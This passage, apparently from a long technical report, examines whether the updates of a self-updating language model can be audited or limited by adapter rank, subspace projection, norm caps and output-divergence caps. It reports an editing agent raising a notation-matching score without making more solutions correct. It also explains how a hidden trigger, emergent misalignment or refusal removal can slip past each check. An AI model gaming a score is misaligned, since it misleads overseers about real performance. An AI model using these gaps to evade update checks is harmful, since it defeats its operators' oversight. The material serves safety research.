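Goworek and colleagues tested Astra as an auditor, giving it weights as plain text and no means of running code. In all 10 runs, it picked out a small language model that they had poisoned during its original training. It picked out one poisoned by later fine-tuning in 7 of 10 runs, and a malicious adapter in 23 of 32 cases. It never found the trigger or described the malicious behaviour. These results suggest that a frontier model could help choose which updates to examine more closely, but it could not yet explain what those updates changed.

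Models also often give confident answers when there is nothing to read. Ahmed scrambled the weights of an image classifier until it performed no better than guessing. Claude Opus 5.5 still named CIFAR-10, an image collection, as the training data, though its confidence fell from 90% to 45%. In Goworek and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered "Pac-Man" for seven of eight scrambled game-playing networks, with a median confidence of 80%. Astra and Opus 5.5 did better on the games, as their accuracy fell to chance when the weights were scrambled.

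Opus also guessed familiar datasets when a network worked well. In one session, it interpreted a network that was 99.57% accurate on satellite images as a classifier of animal photographs. Such guesses would be a serious problem in an audit, because the reader might mistake an unusual update for a familiar one.

Size is another obstacle. Ahmed's networks had about 125,000 weights, which fit in a prompt. Rank-8 adapters on just two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices have slightly more weights than that, and a real update may change hundreds of matrices.

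### Counting false alarms

*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) measures false alarms on harmless updates. The method looks for signs that somebody has poisoned a model's training on a particular task. In tests with three random seeds, it wrongly flagged one, two and one of 48 clean fine-tunes of an 8B Llama model, or 4 of 144 checks.

Three of the four false alarms came from the same model. After it learned to turn tables into sentences, it used the word "record" in nearly all of its answers on that task, while the original model never did. The method can't distinguish a harmless habit like this from planted content without a list of the tasks the model trained on, which an operator with a good log would have. All 48 models shared 1,000 harmless examples, so more varied updates could give a different false-alarm rate.

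Even a false-alarm rate of 2.8% would be a problem for a model that updates itself every hour. In a 30-day month it would accept 720 updates. If 0.5% of those were harmful and the tool caught 90% of the harmful ones, it would raise about 3 correct alarms and 20 false ones, so only about one alarm in seven would be real.

Published false-positive rates need careful reading because the term has more than one meaning. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes a tool that learns a shared dictionary of hidden-state patterns for two models and looks for patterns that fine-tuning changed. It reports 0% false positives in a comparison with similar tools, but it defines a false positive as a test model for which a tool found no pattern that affected the planted behaviour, which most people would call a miss. The paper also reports that the tool's signal appears only when two models differ, but even a harmless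 update makes them differ.

A reported pattern may also mislead even when the update was substantial. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this kind of research, warns that fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents an old feature, and dictionary methods can then mistake it for a new one. If a tool finds a feature for confessing past faults only in the updated model, that doesn't show that the updated model uses the feature or that the old model lacked the ability. The review recommends treating such findings as hypotheses to test.

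An operator could measure a tool's false-alarm rate by running it on updates known to be harmless. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of no false alarms in 300 such updates would be $0.99^{300}\approx5\%$, so finding none would be good evidence that the rate is below 1%. One of Goel and colleagues' small fine-tunes of the 4B Qwen model took about 29 seconds on a single GPU, so 300 of that size would take less than three hours.

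## Does confining updates to an adapter or subspace limit behaviour?

If it is hard to tell what an update changed, operators could instead restrict what it can change. They can confine every update to a low-rank adapter, or block certain directions in the weight matrices. Both methods restrict the weights exactly as specified, but behaviour has been much harder to confine. In experiments, adapters with a single direction have made models misbehave on subjects unrelated to the training data.

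### What an adapter restricts

A rank-$r$ adapter changes a matrix to

$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows. The adapter can move the output only along the columns of $B$ and combinations of them. It restricts nothing else.

In the small example, $B=(0.6, 0.8)$ and $A=(-1,-1.5)$. For a hidden state $h$, the adapter adds $B$ multiplied by the number $Ah$. With $h=(2,1)$, $Ah=-3.5$, so the output moves 3.5 in the direction opposite to $B$. Training could have produced any other direction for $B$. The rank doesn't limit the size of the move either. If every entry of $A$ were 100 times larger, the output would move 350, and the rank would still be one. Most software also multiplies $BA$ by a scaling factor $s$, which an operator can set as high as they like. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) writes this as $\Delta W = sBA$.

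The rank doesn't limit which inputs the update affects, either. The adapter leaves a hidden state $h$ unchanged only if $Ah=0$, which in this example means $h$ is a multiple of $(3,-2)$. Real hidden states have thousands of entries and will almost never meet that condition exactly. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared how narrow fine-tuning shifted a model's hidden states on training prompts and on unrelated test prompts. The two sets of shifts lay in moderately to strongly overlapping subspaces.

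The rank limit also applies to each matrix separately. In a model with 32 layers and seven adapted matrices per layer, even rank-one adapters allow 224 separate changes, one per matrix. The limit also applies to each update separately, which matters more for a model that keeps its updates, because two rank-one differences can add up to a rank-two difference. If software merges a rank-8 adapter into a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix after every update, the total difference could reach full rank after 512 updates. An operator who wants the total change to stay low-rank has to measure the rank of the difference between the current weights and the reference model's weights.

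### How one direction can change behaviour broadly

Emergent misalignment, in which narrow training causes broad misbehaviour, is the clearest evidence that limiting an update's rank is only a weak limit on behaviour. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), it occurs across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods, including fine-tuning with a single rank-one adapter.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the rank-one result that Turner and colleagues reported in 2025. They froze Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and trained one rank-one adapter, with a scaling setting of 256, on risky financial advice. They asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and a second model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, so nonsense did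 not count. The misalignment rate jumped soon after training began.

About 40 examples of safe advice then seemed to remove the misalignment, but the fix was less robust than it first appeared. Rao and colleagues initially failed to misalign the model again, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once they matched the lengths, they succeeded. They also saw no strong sign of the misalignment on a standard benchmark of harmful requests. The model was giving harmful answers to harmless questions, which a test of refusals isn't designed to catch.

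In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained adapters of different ranks for Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 coding answers with hidden security flaws. For each rank, they then collected 800 answers to eight questions unrelated to code.

| Adapter rank | Misaligned, of all answers | Misaligned, of coherent prose answers | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
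| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 79% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 86% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 92% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 93% |

The tightest restriction, a rank-one adapter, produced the most misbehaviour. The misbehaviour rate was 0.3% for full fine-tuning on the same data and about 0.1% for rank-32 adapters trained on secure code. The rank-one adapter barely learned the task, with insecure code in only 1.4% of its answers, compared with 5.4% at rank 64.

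Drake and Eberstadt think that the model already has a direction associated with a misaligned character, and that moving along it makes insecure code slightly more likely. They suggest that a rank-one adapter has too little capacity to learn the coding flaws separately, so training moves the model along this direction instead, while a larger update can learn the flaws alone. In their measurements, the cosine similarity between the shift in hidden states and the misaligned direction fell from 0.17 at rank one to 0.05 at rank 64 and −0.10 with full fine-tuning, which fits this account.

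The effect of rank seems to depend on the model and the data, and nobody can yet predict it for a new update, so higher rank can't be assumed to be safer. In the 7B and 14B versions of the same model, misalignment from insecure code stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. Full fine-tuning of the 32B model on bad medical advice gave 22% misaligned answers, compared with 1% for good medical advice. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) reports that misalignment rose as the rank went from 4 to 128, though with only one run per setting. In that study, full fine-tuning on dangerous datasets produced misalignment rates of 17 to 37% in every model tested.

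People chose harmful training data for all of these experiments, but training an adapter on harmless data can also weaken a model's safeguards. Refusals fell when Antonelli and colleagues used adapters for test-time training on plain prompts.

### What low rank is good for

The best-documented benefit of low rank is less forgetting. Drake and Eberstadt cite a 2024 comparison by Biderman and colleagues, who trained models on code and mathematics. Low-rank adapters tended to learn less of the new subject than full fine-tuning but preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. SEAL's results show that they don't prevent forgetting altogether.

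Confining updates to an adapter doesn't always reduce learning much. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a safety-training method that worked about as well with rank-128 adapters as with full fine-tuning. On two models, attack success and accuracy stayed within about 0.6 percentage points of the results from full fine-tuning. These were large adapters, with about 5% as many parameters as the model. The paper suggests that training fewer parameters may also reduce side effects.

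An adapter may slow a model's drift without changing its direction. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiments, full fine-tuning moved the hidden states about 1.75 times as far as a rank-one adapter did. But with both rank-32 adapters and full fine-tuning, much of the movement was back towards the model as it was before instruction and safety training. The cosine similarity with that direction was between 0.75 and 0.80 for both methods, whether the models were trained on secure or insecure code. This drift did not cause broad misalignment by itself, but it suggests that many small adapter updates could eventually undo as much instruction and safety training as a single large one.

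Low rank also makes an update easier to inspect. A rank-8 adapter changes each matrix along at most eight singular directions, so WeightWatch, which keeps the top 20, would cover the whole change in every matrix it checks. After full fine-tuning, it would leave thousands of weaker directions unexamined. An engineer can also remove an adapter cleanly if it is still a separate file.

### Blocking chosen directions

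Low rank limits how many directions an update can use. To control which ones, software can *project* the update, which means removing the part of it that lies in a protected subspace. Let the columns of a matrix $U$ be the protected directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others. The projected update is

$$\Delta W' = (I - UU^{\top})\,\Delta W,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. To protect the second output in the small example, take $U=(0,1)^{\top}$:

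$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}-0.6&-0.9\\-0.8&-1.2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-0.6&-0.9\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

For $h=(2,1)$, the projected update changes the output from $(5,5)$ to $(2.9, 5)$ instead of $(2.9, 2.2)$. The projected update doesn't change this matrix's second output for any given input.

The method works with both kinds of self-generated update. For an adapter, software only has to project $B$, because $(I-UU^{\top})BA$ equals $\big((I-UU^{\top})B\big)A$. The projection can't increase the rank. For a direct edit, software can project the change in weights before saving it. If a model used Fan and colleagues' helper function to weaken a matrix along a protected direction, the projection would erase the edit.

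Multiplying on the other side protects inputs instead of outputs. If the columns of $V$ are protected input directions, then $\Delta W(I-VV^{\top})$ leaves the output for those inputs exactly as it was. Protecting $h=(2,1)$ in the example gives

$$\Delta W(I-VV^{\top})=\begin{pmatrix}0.24&-0.48\\0.32&-0.64\end{pmatrix},\qquad V=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt5}\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The output for $(2,1)$ is still $(5,5)$. The output for another input, $(1,1)$, moves by $(-0.24,-0.32)$, compared with $(-1.5,-2)$ for the unprojected update.

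### Choosing what to protect

One way to choose the directions is to compare a safety-trained model with the base model it came from. The difference between their weights,

$$\Delta_A = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{base}},$$

includes whatever the safety training changed, so its strongest singular vectors might be where safety is. Safe LoRA, a 2024 method, built its subspace from this difference. Its appeal is that nobody needs a list of harmful behaviours, but the difference also includes everything else the model learned at that stage, such as how to follow instructions. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) narrows the choice by using prompts. It takes the difference between a model's hidden states on harmful and on harmless prompts, gives that difference extra weight, and extracts the top directions once, before fine-tuning begins.

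A second approach protects directions that earlier tasks depend on. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) collects the inputs that a weight matrix receives during general tasks, puts them into a matrix $K$, and requires that

$$\Delta W\,K = 0.$$

The updated matrix then gives the same outputs as before on those inputs. The original aim was to stop safety training from damaging general ability, but for SEAL, $K$ could hold inputs from earlier passages. However, each independent input in $K$ removes one direction available for new learning. If a matrix takes inputs with 4,096 entries and $K$ contains 3,000 independent inputs, only 1,096 directions remain.

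*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) estimates the protected subspace from gradients instead. It computes which weight changes would affect general ability, keeps only the part of each safety update at right angles to them, and periodically refreshes the estimate as the weights change. An operator of a self-updating model would probably want the reverse, which is to protect safety from updates that teach new skills.

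### Does safety have directions of its own?

Blocking weight updates in certain directions to protect safety works well only if those directions mainly affect safety. If a model also needs them to learn mathematics, the block will prevent useful learning too. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights.

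The researchers built candidate safety subspaces from $\Delta_A$ and from separate safety tuning. They then fine-tuned the models on mathematics problems, on harmful answers, or on a mixture with 20% harmful answers. They split each resulting update into a part inside the subspace and a part outside it. An automatic judge rated answers to harmful requests from 1 (least harmful) to 5.

Measured by size, the subspaces weren't special. The share of an update that lay inside,

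$$\frac{\lVert UU^{\top}\Delta W\rVert_F^2}{\lVert\Delta W\rVert_F^2},$$

was about the same for useful updates, harmful updates and randomly chosen subspaces. The effects on behaviour did differ. Here are the scores for Qwen2.5 3B after training on the mixture, when the researchers kept only part of the update:

| Part of the update kept | Mathematics accuracy | Harmfulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
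| None | 61% | 1.47 |
| Random half of the directions | 64% | 1.57 |
| Top half of the alignment directions | 65% | 1.69 |
| All | 73% | 1.99 |

The alignment directions accounted for more of the improvement in mathematics than random directions did, but also for more of the harm. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any update along the alignment directions has a large effect. When they removed these directions, mathematics performance and harmfulness both fell, and mathematics performance fell further than when they removed random directions.

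Another test for a safety subspace compared the main directions of different updates. If safety had its own subspace, safety training and harmful training should change the same directions, since one undoes the other. Instead, useful and harmful updates overlapped most, except in the models with separate safety tuning, where the greatest overlap was between useful updates and the safety tuning.

This is strong evidence against using the aligned-minus-base difference as a filter. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, found a further weakness. They measured whether the gradients of the training examples that damaged safety most pointed back towards the pretrained weights. Even across only the 1,000 coordinates that alignment had changed most, the cosine similarity in Qwen2.5-7B was 0.12 to 0.28 in parts of the last layer and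 about zero in the middle layers. Blocking that direction would probably miss much of what these examples do.

Bach and colleagues reduced the loss of safety from fine-tuning by selecting the training examples, without blocking any direction. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 ordinary instruction examples. The success rate of harmful requests rose from 2.1% to 12.7% when they chose the examples at random, but only to 5.8% when they chose examples with medium-sized gradients.

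A newer projection method has much better results than Ponkshe and colleagues' findings would suggest. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, call it safety-preserving fine-tuning, or SPF. It calculates a new safety subspace at every training step:

1. Compute the task gradient $G^u$ from a batch of ordinary training data.
2. Compute a safety gradient $G^s$ from one example, in which the model refuses to explain how to bypass safety checks.
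3. If the two gradients don't conflict, meaning that their inner product is zero or positive, use $G^u$ unchanged.
4. If they do conflict, find the top $k$ singular directions $U$ of $G^s$, where $k$ is about 10, and use $(I-UU^{\top})G^u$ instead.

The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the models answered, along with task scores. The mathematics score is accuracy, and the code score measures word overlap with a reference answer.

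| Model and training data | Harmful answers before | After ordinary fine-tuning | After SPF | Task score, ordinary | Task score, SPF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 1.5 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 84.9 | 84.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 1.5 | 28.5 | 0.0 | 98.3 | 98.0 |
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 23.6 | 29.4 | 1.8 | 51.5 | 51.5 |
| Mistral 7B, code | 23.6 | 34.5 | 4.2 | 85.6 | 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 12.1 | 14.5 | 0.3 | 80.9 | 80.9 |
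| Qwen2.5 7B, code | 12.1 | 21.8 | 1.5 | 99.3 | 99.2 |

SPF lowered scores on the tasks by at most half a point. When the training data consisted of 100 harmful answers, Llama answered 1.9% of harmful requests after training with SPF, compared with 95.5% after ordinary fine-tuning.

Surprisingly, training on mathematics and code with SPF left the models safer than they were at the start. This may be because the method's third step removes the harmful part of any update that would reduce safety but leaves updates that improve it unchanged. Over many updates, the model would tend to move only towards refusing.

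These results don't directly contradict those of Ponkshe and colleagues, who tested a fixed subspace on finished updates. SPF removes about ten directions during training, recalculating them each time and removing them only when there is a conflict. Zhang, Ma and colleagues also show that the safety gradient is concentrated. In Llama, its top ten directions account for 85% of its squared size, compared with 45% for the mathematics gradient and 35% for the code gradient. Those ten directions may also serve other tasks, but a task with so many other directions available may not need them.

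I find the SPF results encouraging for refusals, though they come from the method's own developers, and the safety tests measured only whether models answered harmful requests. The proof that SPF limits the loss of safety also assumes plain gradient descent, but the experiments used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each weight's gradient separately. Suppose the protected direction is $(0.8, 0.6)$ and the projected gradient is $(0.6,-0.8)$. AdamW's first step is roughly proportional to $(1,-1)$, and about 14% of its length lies along the protected direction. Projecting the total weight change after training as well would remove that component.

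Other researchers are trying to identify the safety directions more accurately. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits hidden states into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The paper proves that this method can recover the safety subspace to any desired accuracy, while searching the hidden states directly leaves an error that can't be removed. But the proof assumes that certain features are relevant to safety and together span a subspace, and researchers dispute whether real language models store safety that way.

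### How behaviour gets around a block

Even with well-chosen directions, later layers can rebuild a blocked behaviour from the outputs that can still change. In the earlier example, projection protected the second output. Suppose the next layer, whose weights don't change, refuses a request when the average of the two outputs is above 4. Before the update the outputs are $(5,5)$, so the average is 5 and the model refuses. After the projected update they are $(2.9,5)$, so the average is 3.95 and the model complies, even though the protected output hasn't changed. If training rewards compliance, it can also lower the first output further. Lowering it to 0.1 gives an average of 2.55, the same as the unprojected update would have produced.

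*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) provides direct evidence that keeping weight updates out of a subspace can fail to limit behaviour. During fine-tuning on bad data, removing a misalignment subspace from the hidden states reduced broad misalignment to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same rank left it at 27.5%. Removing the misalignment subspace from the weight gradients instead had no effect. One likely reason is that the existing weights can already write along the blocked directions, so an update only has to change the inputs those weights receive.

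Changing the hidden states during training seems more promising, but it can also increase misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt removed the misaligned direction from the hidden states during training on insecure code, then tested without the removal, misaligned answers fell to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when they removed a random direction. But when they steered a 7B model by subtracting such a direction from its hidden states during training on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from 24% to 50%. They think the weights learned to compensate for the subtraction, and the compensation remained when the steering stopped. The increase appeared in all three training runs, and steering along random directions did not cause it.

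A protected subspace can also go out of date as the weights change. Suppose a model has only two weights, $x$ and $y$, and its loss of safety is $y+x^2$. At the starting point $(0,0)$, only a change in $y$ has a first-order effect, so an engineer blocks $y$ and lets $x$ change. Ten steps of 0.1 along $x$ take the loss of safety from 0 to 1, even though $y$ never changes. If the engineer recalculated the blocked direction before every step, each step would add at most 0.01, for a total of at most 0.1.

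*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that this happens in real fine-tuning, and that projection protects a model only temporarily because the curvature of the loss pushes training back into the sensitive directions. It proposes tracking those directions as they change and accounting for curvature. SPF tracks the directions, but its theory still allows some reduction in safety at each step. Small reductions could add up in a model that updates itself indefinitely, so a subspace calculated once from the original reference model is unlikely to be enough.

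All of these methods also depend on someone knowing what to protect. Drake and Eberstadt compared the misaligned directions that came from four kinds of bad training data. They corrected for how hidden states vary in general. When training on insecure code was repeated, the resulting directions had similarities of 0.75 to 0.84. The similarity between the directions from insecure code and bad medical advice was only 0.18 to 0.30, and no other pair of data types exceeded 0.12. In the model trained on bad medical advice, removing its own direction cut misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%, but removing the code direction did not help. An operator who had protected a model against misalignment from insecure code would have had little protection against misalignment from bad medical advice.

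Some harms may have no general direction to block. Confining updates to a subspace that protects refusals wouldn't stop a model from memorising a customer's password, because the model can learn a password without changing how it responds to harmful requests.

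## Does limiting the size of an update limit its effect?

An operator who doesn't know which directions to protect could limit the size of updates instead. Software can check a size limit exactly, without a list of harmful behaviours, but an update's size is a poor guide to its effect on behaviour. One model improved its accuracy with an edit that changed two matrices by less than 1% of their norms, while noise amounting to most of a matrix's norm had no measurable effect. Measuring how much the model's outputs change works better, although it can miss changes that affect only a few prompts.

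### What a norm bound guarantees

For a single matrix the guarantee follows directly from the definition of the spectral norm:

$$\lVert\Delta W\rVert_2=\max_{x\neq0}\frac{\lVert\Delta W x\rVert}{\lVert x\rVert},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \lVert\Delta W x\rVert\le\lVert\Delta W\rVert_2\,\lVert x\rVert .$$

In the small example, $\Delta W$ has a spectral norm of 1.80 and the hidden state $(2,1)$ has a length of 2.24, so the output can move by at most their product, 4.03. It actually moves by 3.5. The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, so a cap on the Frobenius norm gives the same guarantee.

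The trouble starts when one layer feeds the next. Take a simplified network that consists of $L$ matrices in a row. Each has spectral norm $s$, and an update changes each by at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of that. Every layer adds its own change and can also stretch the changes from earlier layers. In the worst case, the final output moves by

$$\lVert y'-y\rVert\le s^{L}\big[(1+\varepsilon)^{L}-1\big]\lVert x\rVert .$$

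With 32 layers, $s=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.1\%$, the part in square brackets is 0.0325, but $2^{32}$ is about 4.3 billion, so the bound allows the output to move by up to 140 million times the length of the input. To guarantee that the output moves by no more than 1% of the input's length, $\varepsilon$ would have to be below about $7\times10^{-14}$, and rounding to 16 bits would erase any change that small.

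The bound is loose because it assumes that every layer stretches the change as much as possible. Hidden states in a real model don't line up with the directions that each layer stretches most, and the model also rescales them between layers. The true effect is normally far smaller than the bound, but the formula can't be used to calculate how much smaller, so a norm cap is a rule of thumb.

Text generation amplifies the effects of small weight changes. Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (2026) note in *Scalpel and Brush* that when a model always picks the most probable token, a weight change that alters one choice changes all the text after it. Suppose the first word of a refusal has a score of 5.00 and the first word of a helpful answer has 4.99. An update that lowers the first score by 0.01 and raises the second by 0.01 replaces the refusal with an answer.

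### Small edits that change behaviour

Fan and colleagues' helper function, which weakens a matrix along one direction $u$, changes it by $-\alpha uu^{\top}W$. The size of this change relative to the matrix is

$$\frac{\lVert\alpha\,uu^{\top}W\rVert_F}{\lVert W\rVert_F}=\alpha\,\frac{\lVert u^{\top}W\rVert}{\lVert W\rVert_F}.$$

If the matrix has $d$ outputs and $u$ carries an average share of the weight, the last fraction equals $1/\sqrt d$. For $d=5{,}000$ and $\alpha=0.05$, the change is $0.05/\sqrt{5{,}000}\approx0.07\%$ of the Frobenius norm. Removing the direction completely would change the matrix by 1.4%, so a cap of 2% would let an update erase an average direction from every matrix in the model.

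The 27B model's edit of layer 8 used $\alpha=0.05$ and changed one matrix by 0.6% and the other by 0.1%. These changes imply that $u$ accounted for about 1.4% of the first matrix's squared norm and 0.04% of the second's, compared with 0.02% for an average direction among 5,000. The edit was tiny even though $u$ was unusually strong in the first matrix.

Even smaller sets of weights can matter. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) had Qwen3.5-0.8B, the small looping model that GPT-6 Astra had edited, answer training problems with its reasoning mode off. Syed kept the correct answers and used gradients to find the weights that mattered most for reproducing them. Training only the top 140 of the model's 873 million weights raised its score on MATH-500 from 15.4% to 39.0%, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer.

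Here are several changes with their sizes and effects. The problems and token limits vary between rows, so each row is a separate before-and-after comparison.

| Change | Size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 27B model weakens one direction in layer 8 | 0.6% and 0.1% of the norms of two matrices | 57.2% → 58.3% |
| 27B model raises a timing parameter by 0.5 in 48 layers | A few values per layer | 57.2% → 63.8% |
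| 27B model raises the same parameter by 3.0 in 7 layers | 2.3 times the norm of the change above | 57.2% → 57.8% |
| Astra edits Qwen3.5-0.8B | 131,072 weights, 0.016% of the model | 7.9% → 48.1% |
| Syed trains Qwen3.5-0.8B | 140 weights, 0.000016% of the model | 15.4% → 39.0% |
| Researchers put noise in eight rows of one 27B matrix | About 80% of the matrix's norm | 69.8% → 70.8% |

The two timing edits come from different sessions of the same model. If each layer has $n$ timing values, the edits' norms are $0.5\sqrt{48n}\approx3.5\sqrt n$ and $3.0\sqrt{7n}\approx7.9\sqrt n$. The smaller edit produced the best result of all the sessions, and the larger one produced a gain that could easily be chance. A cap between the two norms would have allowed the better edit and blocked the other, but only by luck.

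The noise in the last row comes from a preliminary test for the repair task. Fan and colleagues overwrote the eight rows with noise 20 times as strong as the matrix's normal spread of values. Assuming about 5,000 rows, this changes the matrix by $20\sqrt{8/5{,}000}\approx80\%$ of its norm, yet the model did as well as before on 24 easy problems with four answers each. At 60 times the normal spread, accuracy fell to 66.7%, a drop that could be due to chance. At 200 times, it fell to zero. A norm cap would have rejected all three changes, although only the last did measurable harm on this small test.

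The number of weights changed is no more reliable as a guide to an update's effect. When Syed trained 1,398 weights chosen by gradient, the model scored 42.9%, but training 1,398 weights in random positions gave only 16.3%. With 139,750 weights in random positions, about as many as Astra changed, the model scored 43.4%. Koltcov and colleagues point out that the original report on Astra's edit didn't compare it with random edits of the same size.

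Most of the gains in the table came from getting a model to finish its answers, which let it use an ability it already had. Qwen3.5-0.8B finished reasoning within the token limit on only 1 or 2 of the 500 problems before Syed trained 1,398 weights, and on about 340 afterward. The unedited model already scored 41.0% with its reasoning mode switched off, and the edited versions did no better in that mode. The 27B model's best edit reduced the share of answers that ran out of tokens from 33.6% to 26.1%.

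That is still a safety problem, because a model that refuses a harmful request often knows how to answer it. Ahmed cites earlier research in which a single direction in the hidden states controlled refusals, and engineers can remove such a direction from the weights. If the direction accounts for only an average share of the weights' magnitude, removing it changes them by less than the 2% cap above.

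A cap also doesn't distinguish real improvements from superficial ones. Koltcov and colleagues had an agent based on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash edit a small mathematics model to raise its score on differential equations, which measured how closely the notation matched a reference answer. The agent changed at most 0.0084% of the weights, and the score rose by 24 to 32% on one type of equation and by a factor of 1.8 to 2.5 on another. A separate check, which the agent couldn't see, showed that the edits had aligned the notation but had not made more of the solutions correct.

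An update size that is safe for one network may also be unsafe for another. In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026), language models wrote the weights of game-playing networks with about 57,000 parameters. Random noise as large as the first update of PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, removed most of the networks' success. When Lehmann asked three language models for weights that could withstand noise, two of them produced networks that tolerated about 10,000 times more noise. Networks written this way are probably an extreme case, but these all had the same architecture, so an operator couldn't have set a safe limit from the architecture alone.

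### Capping each update or the total

A cap on each update doesn't limit where a long series of updates ends up. Suppose a model makes 1,000 updates, each equal to 0.1% of the norm of its original weights. If they all point the same way, the total is

$$1{,}000\times0.1\%=100\%.$$

If their directions are random, they are almost at right angles to each other, because there are so many weights. By Pythagoras's theorem the total is then

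$$\sqrt{1{,}000}\times0.1\%\approx3.2\%.$$

All 1,000 updates pass the same cap in both cases, but in the first the accumulated change is as large as the original weights.

An anchored cap limits the distance from the reference model instead:

$$\lVert W_t-W_0\rVert_F\le R\,\lVert W_0\rVert_F,$$

where $W_0$ is the reference matrix, $W_t$ is the matrix after $t$ updates, and $R$ is the allowed fraction. With $R=1\%$, updates of 0.1% reach the limit after 10 steps if they all point the same way, and after about 100 if they are random. Software can then reject the next update or shrink the total difference until it fits. Shrinking changes every weight in the difference, including those from earlier updates, so the result is a new model that needs its own tests.

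The total change is also informative before it reaches the limit. After 100 updates of 0.1%, a total near 1% means that the updates were mostly unrelated, while a total of 8% means that something keeps pushing the weights in one direction. Such steady movement is worth looking for because Shao and colleagues' self-trained models lost their refusals gradually over many steps. But a model that keeps learning one useful subject could produce the same pattern, so it isn't proof of harm.

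Syed's work shows that changes with modest effects on their own can have a large effect together. Syed split the 1,398-weight edit into parts of 888 and 510 weights and tested each alone. With either part, the model finished about 60 to 65 of the 500 answers. With both, it finished about 340. If the two parts had arrived as separate updates, a tester who tried each one on the original model would have missed most of their combined effect. Testers have to test the updates together, in the version that people will use.

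An anchored cap limits total change only while the reference model stays the same. If an operator makes every accepted update the new reference, the measured distance resets to zero each time and the cap limits only the size of each update. If the reference never changes, a model that keeps learning will eventually reach the cap, and someone will have to decide whether to stop the updates or approve a new reference.

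### Limiting the change in outputs

Instead of measuring weights, an operator can run the reference model and the updated model on the same text and compare their predictions. The usual measure is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. For one position in the text it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

where $p(v)$ and $q(v)$ are the probabilities that the reference and the updated model give to token $v$. It is zero if the predictions are identical. Suppose that, at the start of an answer to a harmful request, the reference model refuses with probability 0.99 and complies with probability 0.01. After an update the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.10. Then

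$$\mathrm{KL}=0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.90}+0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.10}\approx0.071.$$

The divergence is measured in nats because it is calculated with natural logarithms. An operator can average it over many positions and prompts and reject an update if the average is too high. During training, software can also add the divergence to the loss, so that training penalises large values. A direct edit has no optimiser, so the operator would measure the divergence after the edit.

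There is good evidence that the KL divergence from the original model predicts forgetting. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared models fine-tuned on new tasks by reinforcement learning with models fine-tuned on example answers. At similar performance on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had forgotten less. For both kinds of training, the KL divergence measured on the new task predicted the amount of forgetting, and did so better than measures of how far the weights had moved. An operator can therefore run this test using only prompts from the new task, without collecting examples of everything the model used to know.

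But people ran that training, and the forgetting measured was a loss of earlier abilities. Absolute Zero also uses reinforcement learning, and its models still became less likely to refuse harmful requests, so low forgetting on ordinary tasks does not guarantee safety.

The divergence detects changes that look negligible in the weights. In one of Syed's edits, which trained 4,096 weights, the divergence between the edited and unedited models averaged 0.108 nats per token on 38 reasoning transcripts, and their most probable next token differed at 6.8% of positions. That edit was helpful, yet its divergence was higher than the 0.071 nats in the refusal example, where the chance of complying rose tenfold. A high divergence therefore shows that behaviour has changed, but someone still has to check whether the change is good.

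Averages can also hide rare changes. If an update completely changes the answers to one prompt in 10,000, with a divergence of 5 nats on that prompt and none elsewhere, the average is 0.0005 nats, which is too small for any reasonable cap on the average to stop the update. It would help to also report the highest values and to average harmful and ordinary requests separately, but a secret trigger that never appears in the test prompts would still go unnoticed.

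It would be useful to convert an output limit into a limit on the weights, because software could then enforce it without running the model. For small changes there is a formula:

$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}F\,\delta,$$

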